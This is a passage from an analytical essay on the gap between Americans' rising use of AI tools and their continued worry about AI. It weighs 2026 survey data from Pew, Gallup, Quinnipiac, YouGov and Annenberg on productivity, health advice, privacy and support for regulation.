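The explanation with the most support is that people benefit from AI individually, while the harms they fear would affect everyone. In Pew's February survey, 30% of all adults, or about six in ten of the 49% who used chatbots, said chatbots helped their productivity, and 5% of all adults said chatbots hurt it. But 40% expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, and 16% expected a positive one.

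People who use AI at work report modest gains. Nordqvist cites the tracker's estimate that generative AI took up 6.3% of all working hours in May and saved 2.2%. If users work the same hours as everyone else, a user on a 40-hour week saves almost two hours. Kemp (2026) reports in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* that frequent users spend less time searching and writing, though most notice no change in mental effort. Jones (2026) found in *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed* that workers who use AI are more likely to hold good jobs, so the benefits go disproportionately to people who were already doing well.

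One person's refusal to use AI does little to prevent harms that affect many people. An illustrator who fears that image generators will ruin her trade barely protects it by avoiding them, because her clients and competitors can still use them, and she loses whatever time they would have saved her. She therefore has good reason to use the tools while supporting rules that would apply to everyone.

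This explanation is incomplete, though. People are less pessimistic about themselves than about society, but they are still more likely to expect harm from AI than benefit. When Pew asked how AI would affect them personally over the next 20 years, 31% expected a negative effect and 23% expected a positive one. Some users probably find AI useful this year but think they could lose their jobs to it later.

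### Pressure, defaults and low stakes

Most of the growth in AI use was in uses that nobody requires, though employers and schools might also be pushing people to use it. In Quinnipiac's poll, the most common use, and the one that grew most, was looking into topics people were curious about. Even in Generation Z, 63% had used AI this way, compared with 42% who had used it for school or work projects.

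Encouragement at work matters. Gallup found that frequent use is almost twice as common among workers whose manager supports AI. But many people decline when they have the choice. Gallup also found that, among employees who never used the AI their organisation provided, 46% preferred to keep working as they did, 43% cited privacy, security or compliance concerns, and 43% cited ethical opposition. These figures measure access and support, not compulsion, so they don't show how many users would stop if their employer let them.

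AI built into familiar products accounts for some of what surveys count as use. In Pew's survey, 60% of adults said they read the AI summaries at the top of search results, so at least 11% read the summaries without using a chatbot. Pew Research Center's *What do Americans think AI is?* (2026) reports that 36% thought they interacted with AI at least several times a day, more than the 24% who used a chatbot daily. Someone who reads a summary because it appears above the links hasn't really chosen to use AI. But defaults can't explain ChatGPT's growth, because people generally have to seek it out.

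People may also use AI mainly where a mistake matters little. Suppose a search takes ten minutes by hand, while a chatbot answers in one minute and the answer takes two minutes to check. If three in ten answers are wrong and the user then has to search by hand, the average search takes six minutes. A person who trusts AI "only some of the time" still saves an average of four minutes a search, provided the check catches the errors.

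People seem to want a human check. Quinnipiac asked what they would prefer if an AI tool were proven more accurate than a human at reading medical scans. 3% would rely on the AI alone, 14% on a human alone, and 81% wanted both.

But "low stakes" doesn't describe people's use of AI very well. YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026), an April survey of 1,082 adult citizens from an opt-in panel, asked whether respondents had used AI for various tasks and, if not, whether they would consider it.

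| Task | Had used AI for it | Would not consider it |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up the answer to a question | 60% | 20% |
| Health advice | 30% | 42% |
| Advice on a personal matter | 25% | 50% |
| Writing an email to someone | 20% | 52% |
| Generating poetry or lyrics | 13% | 56% |
| Conversation for companionship | 14% | 69% |

More people ruled out AI for writing a poem than for health advice, although a bad poem does less damage. Many refusals seem to be about things people think a human should do, however small the risk. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Yam, 2026) reports that nearly everyone who asks chatbots health questions finds the information helpful. That doesn't show the information is accurate, and people who found it useless may have stopped asking and so dropped out of the group.

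Of the same YouGov respondents, 30% had got health advice from AI, but 54% said that publicly available AI tools should not be allowed to provide medical information, even if they give no definitive diagnosis.

### Does using AI reduce worry?

Heavy users of AI are more hopeful about it than non-users on some questions and no different on others. The Annenberg Public Policy Center defines heavy users as people who used AI many times or almost every day in the past month, and light users as those who used it between once and a few times.

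| View, June–July 2026 | Non-users | Light users | Heavy users |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will be bad for the country | 54% | 40% | 29% |
| AI will be bad for education and skills | 49% | 42% | 31% |
| AI will be bad for children's safety online | 66% | 63% | 55% |
| AI will be bad for jobs | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| AI will be bad for privacy and data security | 68% | 69% | 69% |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 71% | 70% | 63% |
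| Government has done too much | 13% | 8% | 6% |
| Oppose new data centres in their area | 64% | 60% | 60% |

Heavy users expect as much damage to privacy and jobs as anyone else, so they are not simply optimists, and familiarity does not calm people down in general. They are more positive about education, where they may have seen AI help them learn something, but being good at using AI cannot protect their privacy or jobs. Most of them also want more regulation. The eight-point gap between heavy users and non-users in saying the government had done too little could be due to chance, and heavy users were less likely than non-users to say it had done too much.

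The gaps that do exist could arise because use reassures people or because worried people stay away. Pew Research Center's *Why don’t people use chatbots?* (2026) provides direct evidence that worry keeps some people away. It offered non-users five possible reasons for not using chatbots. Lack of interest was a major reason for 60%, concern about their personal information for 54% and doubts about accuracy for 45%. Only 5% thought it very or extremely likely that they would start within a year. The list did not include fears about jobs or human survival, so the survey can't show whether those fears keep anyone from using chatbots.

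The evidence that use reassures people is much weaker. The share of Americans using ChatGPT rose by 26 points between 2023 and 2026. Annenberg's heavy users and non-users differ by roughly 25 points on the country's prospects. If using ChatGPT made a person that much less likely to be mainly concerned about AI, overall concern should have fallen by six or seven points. Pew found 52% mainly concerned in both years, so either use reassures people less than that or something else alarmed them by the same amount. Young adults also don't fit the idea that use reassures people. Two-thirds of under-30s use chatbots, compared with 23% of people over 65, but *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (McClain, 2026) reports that young adults are the most likely to expect AI to be bad for society and for themselves.

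Annenberg's two surveys come closest to testing the question, because 1,241 people answered both. In spring, non-users were 12 points more likely than heavy users to expect AI to harm the country. By summer the gap was 25 points, although the share of all adults expecting harm had not risen. The gap would widen like this if people with a low opinion of AI were giving it up, since the remaining heavy users would be more positive on average. But chance could produce a change about this large in groups of this size, so this is only weak evidence. Annenberg reports how much answers changed on average but not whether the people who cut back in summer had been the most negative in spring, which could be checked with its data.

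The small study that surveyed 114 people three times fits neither account well, since their positive and negative attitudes both weakened. The experiments, including Hoes and Gilardi's, changed what people read, not whether they used AI. A better test would give free access to AI and some training to a random half of a group of non-users, then survey both halves several months later about AI's effects.

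### Privacy, social media and AI

Researchers on online privacy have long described a similar mismatch, the privacy paradox, in which people say they worry about companies collecting their data and then give it away for small conveniences. AI use fits this pattern, as 69% of heavy users in Annenberg's survey expect AI to harm privacy. The usual explanations also apply to AI, namely that the convenience is immediate, the harm is uncertain and distant, and one person's refusal changes little.

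Social media adds pressure from other people, because someone who leaves a platform loses contact with friends who stay. The pressure to use AI is similar but weaker. A student may think chatbots are bad for learning and still use one because classmates do. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 68% of Generation Z expected AI to do more harm than good in education and 42% had used it for school or work projects, so at least one in ten must be in both groups, though the poll did not cover their reasons.

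### What use says about support for AI development

People who use a chatbot find it worth the trouble for a particular task, but that is poor evidence that they support building more powerful systems, since most proposals for a pause would leave today's tools in place. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 77% of adults said AI companies should slow down or stop. If AI use was no less common than in March, at least about two-thirds of people who had used AI must have given one of those answers.

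Non-use is equally hard to interpret. Most people who avoid chatbots say they aren't interested in them, and they may have no objection to other people building them.

AI use could still matter politically if a proposed rule threatens to take away AI tools that people have come to depend on. Pollsters could measure how much users stand to lose by asking what payment they would accept to give up AI for a month, and could then ask whether they would support a rule that made everyone give it up.
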